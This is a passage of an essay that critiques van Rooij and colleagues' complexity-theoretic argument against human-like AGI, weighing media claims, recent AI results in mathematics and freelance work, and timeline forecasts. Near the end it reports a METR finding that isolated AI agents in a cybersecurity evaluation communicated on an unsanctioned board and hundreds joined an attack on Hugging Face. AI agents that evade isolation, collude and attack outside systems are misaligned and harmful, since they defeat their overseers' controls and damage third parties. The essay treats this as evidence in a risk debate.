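This approach allows simulations as computerised thought experiments. A researcher might delete units from a small artificial network to test whether damage could produce a particular pattern of symptoms. If it does, damage is a possible explanation, and if it does not, the researcher has to revise some of their assumptions. Much of the work Yovel describes would be acceptable on these terms. The authors say that most research does not divide cleanly into makeist and non-makeist.

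### Can AI explain minds?

Van Rooij and colleagues say that there is "no way to proceduralise or automate" the explanation of minds, and that cognitive science therefore has to be slow. They base this on the 2021 proofs about Dr. Conjectura in *How hard is cognitive science?*, which cover explanations at several levels.

These proofs rule out an efficient procedure that finds an explanation whenever there is one. If human thought is computation, as the authors accept, the same limit applies to human scientists. They still make progress by guessing, using what they already know and choosing questions they can handle. The proofs do not rule out an AI system doing the same.

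Finding a mathematical proof of limited length is also NP-hard in general, so the same reasoning would suggest that nobody can automate mathematics. But in November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted an algorithm for finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects all the points in a network. The algorithm uses no randomness, and its running time grows in proportion to the size of the network. Whether such an algorithm existed had been an open question for decades. Scott Aaronson (November 2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". The three researchers verified, simplified and clarified the result.

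Cognitive science is harder to automate than mathematics in one respect, because a correct proof settles a mathematical question, while an explanation of behaviour can fit all the data and still be false. Somebody would have to test an AI system's theories on people, which takes time. However, much of the authors' method consists of proving that theories are tractable or intractable. This is theoretical computer science, which AI can now do, so their programme may not have to be as slow as they think.

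## What follows for AGI timelines and AI risk?

Van Rooij and colleagues all but rule out human-like AI for "the next few decades or so" and consider it false and misleading to call AGI inevitable in the foreseeable future.

The theorem does not give a date for AGI. A forecast would also require knowing how complex everyday situations are, how steeply the computation needed for learning rises at that level, and how quickly computers will improve. The paper does not give these figures. If the theorem did apply to human behaviour at everyday complexity, "a few decades" might be far too low an estimate. For example, if the computation needed doubled with every extra bit in the description of a situation, and computing power doubled every year, engineers could add one bit a year and would need about 10,000 years to reach situations of 10,000 bits.

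### From "not inevitable" to "impossible"

Radboud University announced the paper in September 2024 under the headline "Don't believe the hype: AGI is far from inevitable". The headline matches the paper, but the text below it went further. In the Dutch version that Computable ran, van Rooij calls it "impossible" to create AGI with human-level cognition, and calls the attempt hopeless and a waste of raw materials and energy. Guest adds that no conceivable method could achieve what the big technology companies promise, and that humanity would run out of natural resources long before coming close. Computable's own headline was that AI would never be smarter than humans.

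"Impossible" differs only slightly from the paper's description of the engineer's task as "provably infeasible". "Never smarter than humans" changes the claim much more, because the theorem is about resembling people, and a chess program can beat every human player without resembling any of them. "No conceivable method" is also too broad. The theorem covers every way of learning from samples of behaviour, but an engineer might use other information, such as a detailed map of a brain, or let a system learn by trial and error.

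Two of Computable's readers objected that the researchers had overlooked the exponential growth of computing power, and one of them put particular hope in quantum and brain-inspired computers. This objection is weak, because even yearly doubling helps little if the computation needed grows exponentially with the size of the task. Nobody knows a fast quantum method for NP-hard problems either. Another reader compared the clumsy chess programs of 1981 with AlphaZero, which taught itself chess and soon beat Stockfish, one of the strongest programs of its time. This objection is better than it may seem, because AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, without studying human games, so its training was not a case of AI-by-Learning. Still, the researchers regard chess as an easy case because the board, pieces and rules are fixed.

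Van Rooij answered questions about her research for the Dutch website Beste-ID in *Denken is meer dan we denken* ("Thinking is more than we think", January 2025). She wrote that many people believe today's AI systems will soon become AGI or already have, and that she and her colleagues had proved mathematically that this is nonsense. She would rather not call ChatGPT AI, and suggests "automated plagiarism" or "Mechanical Turk" instead, after the eighteenth-century chess machine with a person hidden inside.

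She illustrates intractability with the travelling salesman problem, the task of finding a short enough route through a set of cities. Five cities allow 12 routes, and 20 cities allow more than 10 million billion. She says that no method is guaranteed to work without checking every route. But in 1962 Michael Held and Richard Karp published a guaranteed method that does not check every route. It needs only about 400 million steps for 20 cities, which would take less than half a second on a computer that does a billion steps a second. Their method also becomes impractical as the number of cities grows. Some very large cases can still be solved, even though the problem is NP-hard. In 2006, William Cook and co-workers found the shortest route through 85,900 points from a chip-design problem, using a program that rules out most routes without examining them.

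In her September 2026 post on complexity, van Rooij offers concepts from computer science to build "immunity against hyped claims" about AI. She repeats her view that whatever the mind computes must be tractable. This view does little to support the case against AGI, because if the mind's computations are tractable, a computer with the right program could perform them too.

### What the authors say about risk

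The main text of the paper does not discuss human extinction or the possibility of people losing control of AI. Van Rooij and colleagues concentrate on the damage to psychology and refer readers to other work for most of the social problems. They say that companies can replace workers with AI only by relying on a growing number of hidden, poorly paid and poorly treated workers. Their sources on AI as an ideology include an article by Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres that connects AGI with eugenics and the promise of utopia.

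Van Rooij said more about harm in *Waardengedreven AI* ("Value-driven AI"; van Rooij, 2025), written before the Dutch elections of 2025. She called for honesty about the damage that AI hype does to science and society. She objected to close financial ties between companies and universities, and to universities adopting AI without the consent of staff and students.

In an interview with the magazine *OneWorld*, quoted by the Dutch blogger Meeuwsen (2026), she said that AI companies should be judged by what they make possible, not by what they promise. Her examples were automated warfare, corporate surveillance and the sexual images of women and children that people can generate on X. Meeuwsen does not dispute these harms but thinks she draws her conclusion too easily, since AI models also help with education and science.

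All these harms can come from systems far short of AGI, so van Rooij is alarmed about AI even though she is deeply sceptical about AGI. Her co-authors, including de Haan, may or may not share these opinions.

### Is the theorem a reason not to worry?

Some people have nevertheless connected the paper with reassurance. De Martin (2024), in *Don't believe the hype*, forwarded Radboud's announcement to a mailing list at the Polytechnic University of Turin. Somebody replied that *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, a book published before the journal article, was along the same lines. Its subtitle is *Artificial Intelligence without Fear*.

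The reply was a passing remark and did not set out an argument. A complete one would go like this:

1. There is no feasible way to produce human-level AI.
2. So nobody will build AGI soon.
3. So AGI will not cause a catastrophe soon.

The theorem does not establish the starting point. It covers only learning from samples of behaviour, and Guerzhoy argues that it does not even show that human behaviour is hard to learn.

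Whether the theorem supports the conclusion that "nobody will build AGI soon" depends on what AGI means. *The Problem* (2024) describes AI companies' goal as AI "general enough to do anything a human can do". It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that expects an "unprecedented catastrophe" if smarter-than-human AI arrives this decade. Its description sets a standard of capability, which the theorem does not address.

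In AI-by-Learning, a program succeeds in situation *s* if its behaviour belongs to *B*ₛ, the set of things a person might do there. For somebody worried about risk, the important set is instead the behaviours that achieve some goal, which might be called *G*ₛ. In a chess position where the only winning move is one that no human player would find, the two sets do not overlap. A program that plays the move wins the game but fails the test of human-likeness. A program that instantly multiplies two 20-digit numbers also achieves its goal but fails the test, because people would make mistakes or reach for a calculator.

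Learning to achieve goals can also be easier than learning to imitate people, because success is sometimes easy to check. A game has a winner, software either passes its tests or fails, and a computer can verify a formal proof. Engineers can train a system on these results without any record of what a person would have done.

The authors could answer that general capability includes dealing with people. A system that teaches or negotiates has to predict human behaviour, which is close to what Dr. Ingenia is trying to do. This is a reasonable point about social skills, but it applies less to software, mathematics or biology, and a system with weak social skills could still be dangerous.

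A catastrophe may not require AGI. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board during a cybersecurity evaluation, and that about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A break-in is far from a catastrophe, but this example shows that what AI systems can do is a separate question from whether they resemble human minds.

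Another complexity argument for reassurance is about what AI could do once it exists. The argument is that many practical problems get harder so quickly as they grow that even a very intelligent system might have little advantage over people. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern calls this argument highly unlikely to be right, saying that it relies on many questionable premises and ignores extra resources, constant factors and the large gains that a small advantage in intelligence can bring. A constant factor is a fixed multiple in speed. A machine that takes the same steps as a person but a million times faster has the same computational complexity, yet it finishes a year's work in about 32 seconds.

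Small advantages can matter because they accumulate. A competitor who wins 55% of rounds wins about 84% of 101-round matches and more than 99.9% of 1,001-round matches. Complexity also limits people, so a dangerous system would only have to solve hard problems better than its opponents, not perfectly.

### The evidence from 2026

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) tested AI agents on real paid freelance projects and measured how often their work was judged at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent reached 2.5%. By November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2. Fable still fell short on most projects, but the best score had risen more than sixteenfold in 13 months.

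Progress in mathematics has been even more striking. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, December 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That was more than from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the previous record for a single year was four. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up only a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. This suggests that AI systems do not mainly search through huge numbers of cases for counterexamples.

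These results cannot refute the theorem, but they count against some of what van Rooij and colleagues infer from it. Van Rooij and colleagues wrote that it is a mistake to assume that AI performance will simply continue to improve, because it "cannot scale up", but performance has since improved a great deal. They also saw the shortage of good training data as a sign that the project was infeasible, but whatever shortage there was has not prevented these gains.

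De Haan and his co-authors also say that nobody knows how to realise human-level problem-solving or reasoning in a computer. If "human-level" means as good as people, this is no longer credible for mathematics, where AI systems have solved problems that defeated experts for decades. The question is still open if it means "in the way people do it", because we can't tell from a correct proof whether the system that found it thinks like a mathematician.

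The authors would probably choose the second meaning. They warn that engineers mistake better performance for accuracy, when performance is always relative to a particular measure and dataset. They write that however much AI improves, it will be "off by light-years" as an imitation of people. On this view, freelance work and open problems are two more measures, and a high score on either is not evidence that a system is human-like.

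That is a fair but incomplete defence of the claim about human-likeness. The theorem's standard is only slightly better than chance, and language models predict the next word of human writing far better than chance. De Haan and co-authors could reply that writing is a small part of human behaviour, but it is not trivially simple.

The defence also narrows the authors' forecast. If no amount of useful work counts as evidence about "human-level" AI, the forecast is not about the AGI that companies are trying to build or that MIRI fears. These particular measures are hard to dismiss as artificial, because clients had paid for the freelance projects and nobody knew the answers to the open problems in advance.

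### Current forecasts

Forecasters disagree widely about when AI will match or exceed people. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the forecasting group AI Futures Project expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027. Its authors give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory.

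In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, hosted by Dwarkesh Patel (November 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gave a later estimate for full automation, with a median of 2040. Erdil also saw about a 20% chance that AI would rapidly improve itself and surpass every human expert before 2029.

These forecasts are about different events, so their dates are not directly comparable. Neither rests on a proof about complexity. Even the AI Futures Project agrees with de Haan and his co-authors that AGI is not inevitable, since its forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows development by much. Anyone who wants governments to stop or delay AGI has to agree too, because there would be no point in trying to prevent something inevitable.

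Full automation by 2040 is also compatible with the authors' forecast, since the systems that did the work might be nothing like human minds. The two conflict only if the theorem is meant to rule out capable AI as well. Even then, "astronomically unlikely" would be too strong for anyone with doubts about the argument. Someone who is 90% sure that the theorem rules out full automation, and would otherwise accept Erdil's even odds for 2040, would still give it a 5% chance of happening by then.
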